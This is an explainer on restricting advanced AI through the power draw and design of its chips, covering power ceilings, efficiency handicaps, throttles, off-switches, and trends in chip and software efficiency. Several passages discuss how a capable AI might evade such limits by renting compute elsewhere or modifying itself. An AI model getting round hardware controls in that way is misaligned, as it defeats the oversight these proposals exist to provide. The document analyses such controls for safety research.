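# Limiting Advanced AI Through the Power Consumption of Its Hardware

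## What does it mean to limit AI by its power consumption?

Limiting AI by its power consumption means restricting how much electricity its hardware may draw, or building hardware that does less computing with the electricity it draws. Because AI can't run without electricity, either limit could serve as a safety measure. The concern is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds them and that people might be unable to control. The idea predates the current AI boom but remains marginal, appearing in self-published essays, forum posts and a few papers. Most of these are about slower or fewer chips rather than chips that use more energy for the same computing. Telling the proposals apart requires a few units of measurement.

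### Watts, joules and operations per second

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. A 1,000-watt heater uses 1,000 joules every second, so in an hour it uses 3.6 million joules, or one kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household electricity bill.

Physically, an AI model does an enormous amount of arithmetic. A single step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Most of this arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are chips built to do it quickly. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), the computer architect John Hennessy attributes the success of such chips to specialisation. He explains that a chip tailored to one kind of work does more operations each time it accesses memory and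 needs less control machinery.

A hypothetical chip draws 1,000 watts and does 10^15 (a million billion) operations per second. Dividing the watts by the operations per second gives the energy it uses per operation, which is 10^-12 joules (a trillionth of a joule).

Makers quote a chip's peak speed, but chips do less in practice because they are often idle until data arrives. To calculate the total computing used to train a model, Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* therefore multiplies the training time, the number of processors, their peak speed and the fraction of the time they are working. A thousand of the invented chips, running for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, do about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. If they draw full power throughout, they use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours.

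That calculation is for training, which produces a model from data. Running the finished model is called inference. A power limit that constrains training delays the next model, while one that constrains inference slows down an existing model or reduces how many copies can run at once.

### Ceiling, handicap and throttle

Operations per second equal watts divided by joules per operation. There are three ways to intervene on these quantities, and people easily confuse them.

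A **power ceiling** is the maximum number of watts that a chip, a server or a whole site may draw. Under a ceiling of 100 watts, the invented chip can perform only 10^14 operations per second, because each operation still uses 10^-12 joules.

An **efficiency handicap** is a design that makes a chip use more energy per operation than it needs to. A tenfold handicap raises the energy per operation to 10^-11 joules. The chip's speed then depends on the electricity supply and the cooling. An owner who can supply 10,000 watts to the chip and remove the heat gets the original speed with a higher electricity bill, while an owner who has only 1,000 watts per chip gets a tenth of that speed. A handicap on its own therefore raises running costs, but it limits speed only where power is scarce or capped.

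A **throttle** makes the chip do fewer operations per second, permanently or on command, however much power is available. Throttled to a tenth of its speed, the invented chip does 10^14 operations per second and its draw falls to about 100 watts. (A real chip uses some power even when idle, so its draw would fall by less and its energy per operation would rise a little.)

| Invented chip | Power (watts) | Operations per second | Joules per operation |
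| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^-12 |
| Ceiling of 100 watts | 100 | 10^14 | 10^-12 |
| Tenfold handicap, ample power | 10,000 | 10^15 | 10^-11 |
| Tenfold handicap, 1,000 watts available | 1,000 | 10^14 | 10^-11 |
| Throttle to one tenth | 100 | 10^14 | 10^-12 |

The ceiling and the throttle have the same effect here, but their effects differ once chips improve. If engineers cut the energy per operation tenfold, to 10^-13 joules, the new chip can again run at 10^15 operations per second under the 100-watt ceiling, so the ceiling no longer slows it. Under the throttle, the new chip still does 10^14, now on 10 watts. A tenfold handicap on the new chip only reproduces today's unrestricted chip. *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips* (2024), by the science-policy writer William Burns, cites a doubling time of 2.29 years for computations per kilowatt-hour between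 2008 and 2023. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes under eight years.

Another variant rations energy instead of power. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes electricity as "the food of machines" and suggests limiting an AI's kilowatt-hours as a graduated punishment for breaking its rules, with switching it off as the equivalent of a life sentence. Without any change to the chip itself, an allowance of 12 kilowatt-hours a day would let the invented chip run at full power for half the day or at half power all day.

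The throttle has the most detailed recent engineering behind it of the three devices. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), by Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton, contrasts it with two cruder tools. A fixed cap on a chip's performance leaves it unable to run the most advanced models, and a full shutdown also stops any harmless work sharing the chip. The proposed throttle would let an accelerator run at full speed until someone had cause for concern. The AI would then have to produce work of the same quality more slowly, or keep up its pace by using a weaker model. In the paper's simulations of an Nvidia accelerator, cutting a single memory resource to an eighth reduced performance by as much as 80 per cent. The throttle is meant to control speed, and any change in power draw is a side effect. An off-switch is the extreme form of a throttle, and *Embedded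 Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building one into the chip, largely because valuable chips end up in places with little oversight, where thieves or unauthorised users can reach them.

### The argument and the doubt

Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, send it across the world and rewrite it, and a capable AI might do all of this to itself. But every running copy needs a machine and electricity to power it. A restriction on the machine therefore applies to whatever software runs there, including software that nobody has examined or understood. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that regulators can detect computing hardware, deny people access to it and count it in ways that do not work for a model's abilities or its training data.

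The doubt is just as short. A sufficiently capable AI might get rid of the limit, or move to machines that have none.

People who propose limits tend to recognize that an AI might get around them, and then assume that it can't. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) wanted to hold an AGI at or below human level by restricting its resources, but wrote that limited starting hardware "is not a real restriction" if the AGI can buy computing power online or change its own structure. They therefore proposed adding software rules against self-modification. They reasoned that a human-level AI would not be persuasive enough to talk people into lifting the rules, though they conceded that preventing self-improvement might be very difficult. Ma and Forzani assume that neither the AI nor a human attacker can alter the circuits on the chip. The kilowatt-hour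 ration in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* works only while people control the power outlets. Each proposal depends on an assumption of this kind, though some are safer than others, since rewiring a chip is much harder than renting another one.

### Who proposed what

*Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (Berglas, 2008), a self-published essay that reached its ninth draft in 2012, offered an early and blunt version of the idea by proposing to make it illegal to build faster chips. Anthony Berglas feared that a computer as good at programming as people are would write improved versions of itself, each better at programming than the last. A small team anywhere could write the software for that, but a chip factory takes large investments and many specialists. He modeled the proposal on the control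 of nuclear fuel. Making a bomb is relatively easy for anyone who already has the plutonium, so states control the plutonium.

Berglas also suspected that a ban on new chips would come too late. Ordinary desktops could already recognise speech with nearly human competence, a task that occupies well over 0.01 per cent of the brain's volume, so a machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop would probably match the whole brain. Ideally, Berglas wanted the world to destroy existing processors too and return to computers with about 10 megahertz and 1 megabyte of memory, like the desktops of around 1990. Berglas thought these were adequate for almost everything except fancy video games, and hoped the restrictions would delay AI by decades or centuries. The essay uses "power" to mean computing power, and its proposal does not involve electricity.

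The pseudonymous essayist Gwern took up the suggestion and asked whether it was feasible. Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* considers restricting the pace of chip improvement, the long-running trend by which chips hold ever more transistors at ever lower cost, and identifies the factories as the weak point. Fewer than fourteen companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing, and a single leading plant cost billions of dollars, so a government would have few targets to regulate. Gwern's aim was nearly the reverse of Berglas's, however. Gwern was considering how to delay whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain, which needs vast computing power. An AGI written from scratch might need much less, so slowing the hardware would make it more likely that such an AGI arrived first, which should trouble anyone who fears that kind of AGI most. The essay also counts lives lost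 to slower economic growth among the policy's harms, and it argues only that the policy could work, not that it would be right.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy wrote that "memory, clock speed, or electricity must be restricted" to keep an AGI near human level, but their detailed recommendations concern memory and processing speed. They cited 10^17 operations per second, the output of a hundred hypothetical chips, as an upper bound for the human brain. They warned that even a lower number might not be safe, because evolution may not have found the most efficient way to think.

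In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) looked for measures that would cover every AI on Earth, not just one. One approach was to restrict access to a scarce input that AI needs. They listed six candidates: supercomputers, programmers, knowledge of how to create AI, chip factories, internet access and electricity. They judged chip factories the rarest, with about 200 in the world, but noted that closing them might not help if enough computers already exist. Such restrictions would need a global authority and would do significant economic damage. The electricity option would cut off the power supply and leave the chips unchanged. Ulrik Horn, who works on the electric grid, makes a more modest case for restricting electricity in *Ulrik Horn's Shortform*, on the grounds that it is roughly a quarter of a data centre's cost and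 that governments already regulate the grid heavily.

The lowest limits come from a forum post, Cogliati's *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*. Nuclear engineers calculate how much uranium can safely sit in one place, and Cogliati wanted an equivalent for computers. He considers the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory and a speed of about 25,000 operations per second, almost certainly safe by itself, arguing that a normal human vocabulary would not fit in its memory. The Cray-1 supercomputer of 1975 is probably safe, since programmers have had machines of that class for decades without producing an AGI. Any of the ten fastest supercomputers of 2023 is almost certainly dangerous. The gap between the two ends is a factor of about 2.4 trillion, which shows how little anyone knows about where the safe limit lies. Because owners can link small computers into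 large ones, Cogliati would set the legal limit at least a thousand times below the level believed safe, stop the production of powerful chips and remove the existing ones.

Limits this low make sense only to someone who thinks AGI needs little hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes called 10^14 operations per second a very conservative upper bound on what AGI needs. That is about the speed of one gaming GPU, and a tenth that of the invented chip. A commenter objected that GPUs reach such speeds only on dense, regular arithmetic and would be much less efficient at imitating the brain, whose activity is sparse. If Byrnes is right, a limit that allows ordinary personal computers does not prevent AGI.

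In *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, Cogliati later supposed that an AGI which reliably avoids harming others needs more hardware than one which does not. A limit set between those two levels would permit only the harmful kind. One reader replied that a randomly created superintelligence has practically no chance of being ethical anyway, in which case nothing would be lost. The same post quotes limits proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. They would restrict hardware with a capacity of 15,840 trillion operations per second or more, roughly sixteen invented chips, and chips from manufacturing processes of 28 nanometres or smaller. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) considers a cap of 5,000 trillion operations per second, which would let an owner keep five of Nvidia's H100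 accelerators. Its catalogue of past advances in AI methods suggests that such caps alone would probably not slow new discoveries dramatically, because many of those advances needed less computing than the caps allow. Both caps limit operations per second but not the energy used per operation.

Burns connects chip design with energy, but for a different reason. He wants to limit the race to pack more transistors onto chips because it produces heat, waste and demand for new power stations, and he wants society to decide how much computation is enough. His aim is to use less electricity, which is also what the public usually demands. Scientific American's *AI Needs to Be More Energy-Efficient* points to American data centres, whose annual consumption rose from about 60 billion kilowatt-hours in the mid-2010s to 176 billion in 2023.

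Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for AI hardware that wastes energy on purpose. The closest work is *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Stiefel and Coggan (2020) argue that present-day semiconductor computing uses so much energy that it will prevent a superintelligence from emerging. This limit would be unintended, and it would last only as long as chips stayed that inefficient.

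## How much power does advanced AI need, and how fast is that changing?

A leading AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, as much as a countertop microwave, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress. The invented chip in the previous section therefore has a realistic power draw, though it is slow by current standards. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, at up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per second per watt, so one operation takes about 7 × 10^-13 joules. The newer B200 does about three times as much per watt as the A100 of 2020, so it takes roughly 4 × 10^-13 joules per operation, and the whole chip performs roughly 2.3 × 10^15 operations per second.

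These figures are for 16-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a chip's listed speed depends on how many bits are used. AI Chip Wars (2026), an anonymous tracking site, lists Nvidia's Rubin chip at 50 × 10^15 operations per second, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers.

### From one chip to a gigawatt

Live Science's *Why do AI chatbots use so much energy?* says an older server with eight A100 chips draws up to 6.5 kilowatts. Newer data centres use racks of 72 chips. A forum post, *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), estimates that a site drawing one gigawatt holds about 5,500 of these racks, or 400,000 chips. That is about 180 kilowatts per rack and 2,500 watts per chip. The chip uses about 1,000 of those watts, or 40 per cent, the same proportion given in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The rest goes to cooling, networking and other equipment,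 so a power ceiling measured at the site's electricity meter would have to be about 2.5 times as high as one measured at the chips to allow the same hardware.

For someone running a finished model, memory matters more than speed. A downloadable model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 500 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 4 bits. AI Chip Wars lists AMD's MI455X with 432 gigabytes of memory, so two of them could hold the model with room for working data. If they draw about as much power as other accelerators, running one copy takes around 5 kilowatts including cooling, an amount a house can supply. The two chips can answer many requests at once, so the power per conversation is far lower.

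Training takes much more power. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* puts the largest training run at over 100 megawatts, about twenty times as much as GPT-3's training in 2020. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, which would make the increase since 2020 more than fiftyfold. Poleg's chart may be missing some of the largest runs because its database has fewer figures for power than for computing. A recent frontier run involves about 10^26 operations, and companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run.

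The largest AI data centres now draw about as much power as a large city. San Diego, for comparison, averages about 800 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first at 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts in Wisconsin in 2028. These figures cover only the computing hardware, and cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 40 per cent at peak. Epoch AI often infers the figures from satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. All AI data centres together had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand.

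### How fast chips improve

Epoch AI estimates that leading chips become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, based on the speed and power draw of chips released at different dates. However, its published figures are inconsistent. A gain of 40 per cent a year doubles efficiency every two years, as Epoch AI reported in 2024, but its November 2026 overview pairs the same 40 per cent with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies a gain of only 29 per cent a year. The threefold gain from the A100 to the B200 took four years, or about 32 per cent a year. A range of 30 to 40 per cent a year seems safe.

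Part of the past gain also came from using shorter numbers, down from 32 bits to 8 or 4. There is little room to shrink them further.

Better chips have not reduced AI's total power consumption, because developers buy more of them. The computing used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) compares this with the effect William Stanley Jevons described in 1865, in which using a resource more efficiently led people to use more of it.

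### How fast software improves

Software progress here means needing less computing to reach the same capability. If the computing required falls by a factor of g each year and g is 3, a model that took 900 units in 2024 takes 300 in 2025 and 100 in 2026.

Researchers estimate g in two main ways. One is to choose a score on a benchmark (a standard test), find the models that reached it with the least computing at each date, and fit a line through them. The other is to fit a single statistical model to computing, date and score across many AI models. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that Epoch AI published in February 2026, collects results from both and gives a best guess for g of about 10, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

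Other estimates are both lower and higher. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then kept only openly available models, whose prices depend less on how hard companies are competing, and divided out the falling price of hardware, which left a g of about 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line for each capability level and averages the slopes using subjective weights, so its estimate of 60 depends partly on the author's judgement of which levels matter.

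Fitting a trend line to only a few models can give badly wrong estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computing, which extrapolates to an efficiency gain of 240 million times a year. Companies often keep their computing figures private, and the statistical models tend to assume, wrongly, that all companies have equally good software at any given date. According to the Epoch AI post, correcting that assumption could make one estimate of progress as much as nine times slower. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models AI doing AI research and finds that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty over whether progress would then accelerate by itself.

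Some software improvements work better the more computing a developer has. In one set of experiments, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design at a scale of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If much of g comes from improvements like this, a limit that stops training runs from growing would also lower g. The experiments were tiny, though, so applying their results to frontier models is a long extrapolation.

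*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) offers some evidence from real models that software progress helps developers who are catching up more than those in front. It attributes advances at the frontier mainly to more computing, and finds that shared algorithmic progress improved efficiency only by a factor of 7.5 over its sample period. Yet the computing needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. That pattern would make it harder for a limit to keep an existing capability out of reach.

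Most of these estimates concern training. Evidence on the energy used to run models is thinner and points to slower gains. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared downloadable models on fixed hardware and found no detectable trend in joules per benchmark point. Newer models scored higher, but on two of the three hardware platforms, the energy use of models that reason at length before answering rose at least as fast as scores did. The best models still improved on the oldest by 5 to 32 times, depending on the platform. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) varied the chips as well as the models and found that newer pairings generally gave better answers for less energy. Joules per point is an imperfect measure because the last points on a test are usually the hardest to get. Still, g is a poor guide to how fast the electricity needed to run AI will fall.

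### From the data centre to the desktop

The third trend is the delay before a frontier capability runs on one consumer machine. In an analysis with data up to August 2025, Epoch AI compared the benchmark scores of the best models with those of models small enough for a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500. The small models were 6 to 12 months behind. For instance, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent on a test of difficult science questions in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 per cent in July 2025. Small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer.

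Downloadable models of any size have lagged the frontier by about four months since January 2026, on Epoch AI's combined measure. Reaching the same ability on a desktop takes longer. In a talk written up by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that it would take about 18 months, until late 2027, for a new, smaller model running on one gaming GPU to match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models. GLM 5.2 itself is too large to fit on one.

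A gaming GPU draws a few hundred watts, so any power ceiling low enough to exclude one would also exclude much ordinary computing. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that controlling AI through computing hardware would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a model is much harder than running one, so that point is further off than the desktop figures suggest.

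### What electricity costs

A site drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a plausible US industrial price, that electricity costs about $700 million. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* puts the price of renting that much computing at about $12 billion a year, so electricity makes up about 6 per cent of that price. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would make up 11 per cent. Both shares are well below the quarter that Horn assumed.

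This makes an efficiency handicap considerably less effective. A tenfold handicap would raise the power bill from $0.7 billion to $7 billion, but the total cost only from $12 billion to about $18 billion, before counting the extra equipment needed to deliver the power. As Ostrovsky puts it, operators willing to pay for chips will probably be able to pay for power too.

The extra equipment is the bigger obstacle. Epoch AI (2025) estimates that an AI data centre costs about $29 billion per gigawatt to build, and according to the forum post, Nvidia's servers account for about $20 billion of a gigawatt site's cost. That leaves roughly $9 billion for buildings, electrical systems and cooling. If those costs grew in proportion to power, the handicapped site would cost about $110 billion. It would also need 10 gigawatts, while the largest American power plant can generate about 7. A rich company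 might manage this by spreading the chips over several sites, but it could not do so quickly or secretly.

### How long a handicap lasts

Suppose that chips carry a handicap of k. On the first day, reaching a given capability takes k times as much energy. After t years, better software has cut the number of operations by g^t, and the energy is k / g^t times the original. The handicap has worn off when g^t equals k, which happens after

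t = ln k / ln g years.

With a tenfold handicap, that is 2.1 years if g = 3 and one year if g = 10, which is Epoch AI's best guess.

| Handicap | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |

Because the formula is logarithmic, a much larger handicap adds little delay. Raising the handicap from tenfold to a thousandfold makes the hardware a hundred times worse but only triples the delay.

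The table assumes that the energy per operation stays fixed. If makers are allowed to keep improving their chips by 40 per cent a year, and the handicap is a multiple of the energy the best chip would use, hardware progress adds to software progress and the delay falls from 2.1 years to 1.6. More spending shortens it further. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger investment and better algorithms to get combined growth of about tenfold a year, using a lower figure for software than Epoch AI's best guess. At that rate, too, a tenfold handicap causes a delay of about a year.

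"Worn off" means only that handicapped chips can do what unrestricted chips could do at the start, with the same energy. Unrestricted chips would have improved in the meantime, so AI stays about t years behind where it would have been for as long as the handicap is in force. The delay could be longer than the table shows if less computing also slows software research, or shorter if AI systems find efficiency gains themselves.

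### The brain and the physical floor

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Comparing its efficiency with a chip's requires a guess at how many operations per second it performs, which nobody knows. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which Forethought, its publisher, calls a rough note, puts the learning of a human lifetime at 10^24 operations. Spread over about 30 years, that is 10^15 per second, or 5 × 10^13 per joule. A B200 does about 2.3 × 10^12 per joule, so the brain is roughly 20 times more efficient on this estimate. The ratio is about 2 with Byrnes's figure of 10^14 operations per second, and about 2,000 with the upper bound of 10^17 that Trazzi and Yampolskiy cited.

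Physics allows far greater efficiency than either. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It equals *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (unrelated to the handicap k) and *T* is the absolute temperature, and at room temperature it is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Forethought assumes about 10 erasures for each operation on 8-bit numbers, which allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. If today's chips perform 10^13 operations per joule, a figure that suits low-precision arithmetic, efficiency could still improve by a factor of about three million. Current kinds of chip could improve by a factor of only about 200, which would take about 16 years at 40 per cent a year. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

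Forethought estimates that AI software could become about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more efficient. Five of these come from comparing the 10^24 operations in a human lifetime with the 10^29 it assumed a future model would take to train. Recent frontier training runs take about 10^26, so that gap may be closer to two orders of magnitude. The other seven or so rest on judgements about how much better a model's data and algorithms could be than a brain's. Even if the total were much lower, software gains could still cancel a thousandfold handicap several times over.

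### Do energy needs rule out superintelligence?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, put figures on their energy argument against superintelligence by multiplying four numbers:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power of one brain, which they put at 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for equivalent computing. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the AI must surpass, and s is the multiple by which it must surpass them. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. The estimated power requirement is 7.8 × 10^24 watts if G is eight billion and 9.7 × 10^14 watts if G is one. Even the smaller figure is about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

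Nearly everything depends on f, which they put at 2.7 × 10^13. They derived it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, which scales to 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain. Since the simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than life, they multiplied by 30,000 as well. (There seems to be a slip along the way. They give the ratio before this last step as 9 × 10^8, but 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 2.25 × 10^8. The argument doesn't depend on a factor of four.)

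The obvious objection is that f measures what it takes to imitate a brain's biology, which an AI need not do. Stiefel and Coggan answer that the same amount of computation has to happen in any case, and that leaving out the biological detail might save a factor of 1,000. They compare a car with an ox, which are built differently but do the same work to pull a cart a given distance. The comparison seems to weaken their argument, because f corresponds to a car that also simulates the ox's muscles while it drives.

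Their method favors the chip if we instead ask how much energy a brain needs to imitate a chip. A person doing arithmetic by hand manages perhaps one operation per second on 20 watts, or 20 joules per operation, which is about 5 × 10^13 times what a B200 uses. That factor is even larger than f. The brain and the chip are each very inefficient at imitating the other step by step, which reveals little about how much energy either needs to solve a problem in its own way.

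Measurements of working AI are more informative. Language models produce text in tokens, each about three-quarters of a word. *Photons = Tokens* gives a mid-range figure of 1.8 joules per token, and *Position* (2026) gives 3 to 4 joules for a model of 65 billion parameters. Producing text at the pace of speech, about three tokens a second, therefore takes 5 to 12 watts, less than a brain uses. Large models that reason at length need more, and Stiefel and Coggan explicitly reject text production as proof of human-level intelligence. But a theory that matching one brain takes hundreds of times the American electricity supply seems hard to reconcile with a machine that can discuss science on a few watts.

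The equation's inventors invite readers to try other values. With a 20-watt brain and an f of 20, an AI three times as capable as one person needs about 1.2 kilowatts. With an f of 2,000, it needs 120 kilowatts, less than one rack of 72 chips draws. An AI three times as capable as all eight billion people combined would need about 10 terawatts even with an f of 20, which is eight times the generating capacity of the United States. On these numbers, energy does not prevent a superhuman AI from existing, but it limits how many copies can run at once.

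## How could chips be built to waste energy or run slower?

Slowing a chip down usually makes it more efficient, so a power ceiling that forces chips to run slower tends to undo a handicap built into their efficiency. A designer who wants a chip to waste energy therefore has to add the waste deliberately.

### Why a slower chip usually wastes less

A chip computes by switching billions of transistors on and off. Each switch charges or discharges a tiny store of electricity, and the power this takes is approximately

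P = C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the switching parts hold per volt. V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency, the number of steps the chip takes per second. Dividing both sides by f gives the energy per step, C × V², which depends on the voltage but not on the clock. Lowering the clock alone therefore slows a chip without reducing the energy each operation uses. But a slower clock gives each transistor more time to switch, so it can work at a lower voltage, and chips normally lower the clock frequency and voltage together.

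If a chip's voltage and frequency both fall to 80% of their usual values, its power falls to about 51% (0.8² × 0.8), while its speed falls only to 80%. Each operation therefore uses 64% as much energy. The hypothetical 1,000-watt chip would draw 512 watts and still do 8 × 10^14 operations per second.

If the voltage could keep falling in step with the clock, a 100-watt ceiling would leave that chip with 46 per cent of its speed, rather than the tenth given by the simpler calculation in the first section. In practice, transistors stop switching reliably below a certain voltage, and leakage and memory use some power at any clock speed. Suppose 200 of the chip's 1,000 watts are fixed and the voltage can't go below 0.6 of normal. At a tenth of its clock speed, the chip draws 200 + 800 × 0.6² × 0.1 watts, or 229 watts, so each operation takes 2.3 times as much energy as at full speed. The chip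 is most efficient at a speed between these two, and a power ceiling set far enough below what it draws there handicaps it by making each operation take more energy than at full speed.

### What power caps do to real chips

Data-centre GPUs already come with an adjustable ceiling, which engineers call a power cap. When the chip's draw reaches the cap, the chip lowers its clock. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), from the supercomputing centre in Erlangen, Germany, tested caps on Llama 3 8B, a small language model. These are the results for running the model on Nvidia's H100:

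| Cap (watts) | Tokens per second | Speed, % of full | Energy per token, % of full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 700 | 2,191 | 100 | 100 |
| 600 | 2,155 | 98 | 87 |
| 500 | 2,028 | 93 | 77 |
| 400 | 1,833 | 84 | 68 |
| 300 | 1,473 | 67 | 64 |
| 200 | 781 | 36 | 80 |

The energy column assumes that the chip draws exactly its cap. Efficiency peaks at 300 watts and then worsens, as expected from the equation and the fixed draw. Training the same model at 400 watts reduced speed by 18 per cent and energy use by about 30 per cent. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review, reports a similar trade-off for the older and larger LLaMA-65B, where capping reduced energy use by 22 to 24 per cent and performance by 5 to 8 per cent.

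Meta has used this effect to get more computing out of a fixed electricity supply. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt site filled with Nvidia's GB200 accelerators, which can draw up to 1,200 watts each. Simulations projected that a 1,000-watt cap would slow each chip by 5 per cent, and a 900-watt cap by 12 per cent. Because lower caps leave power for more chips, the site would do 9 per cent more work at 1,000 watts per chip than at 1,200. Meta planned for 960 watts, which allowed about 86,000 chips instead of 74,000, and raised the cap to 1,020 watts after measurements showed there was power to spare. A regulator who capped a building's power should expect its owner to do the same, buying more chips and running each at lower power.

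How much a power cap slows a chip depends on the work. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues at Emerald AI, 2026) reports measurements from 131 training runs on Nvidia's H200, with caps from 200 to 700 watts. Averaged over the caps, every job lost a smaller share of its speed than of its power. For conventional models, the typical ratio of power saved to speed lost was 1.27, so cutting power by 30 per cent would reduce speed by very roughly 24 per cent. For fine-tuning (further training) of models that use only part of their network for each token, the ratio was 2.10, and the same cut would reduce speed by about 14 per cent. The H200 stays under a cap by slowing its arithmetic units while its memory runs at the usual rate, so work that mostly waits for memory slows less.

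Generating text is the extreme case of work that a power cap usually barely slows. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) found that an H200 chip rated at 700 watts usually drew only 147 to 292 watts while generating text, because it spent most of its time waiting for data. Changing the cap between 280 and 700 watts changed the speed by less than 3 per cent. The cap mattered only when the chip produced many long answers at once, and then a 280-watt cap cut the speed by up to 44 per cent. The tests used small models in a software mode that left the chip idle between steps, so a busy commercial server would probably reach its cap sooner.

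Below a certain level, a power cap can also slow a chip sharply and make it waste energy. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter model on a server with two of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. When the model worked on one mathematics problem at a time, it produced about 48 tokens per second whether the cap was 400, 500 or 600 watts per GPU. At 300 watts it ran 3.1 times slower, and the whole server used 2.5 times as much energy per token as at 400 watts. But when the same server handled four requests a second, 300 watts was the most efficient cap tested. Anyone relying on this effect would need to know the chip's workload in advance.

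Chips don't always stay under very low power caps. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger et al., 2026) found that an H200 with a 200-watt cap drew about 250 watts in memory-heavy work. AMD's MI300X exceeded caps below 400 watts in the Llama tests. Even at 200 watts, the two Nvidia chips in those tests kept about a quarter to a third of their full speed. To slow a current accelerator tenfold, a regulator would therefore need something other than the chip's existing power cap.

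### Ways to build in waste

A true handicap has to raise the energy per operation at any power setting. According to the equation, a designer can do this by raising the voltage or the capacitance. The designer can also make the chip switch more often for each useful result. Burns points out that almost all the power supplied to a chip becomes heat, so the wasted energy does too. He adds that heat trapped in a tightly packed chip damages its surroundings and makes the whole system less reliable.

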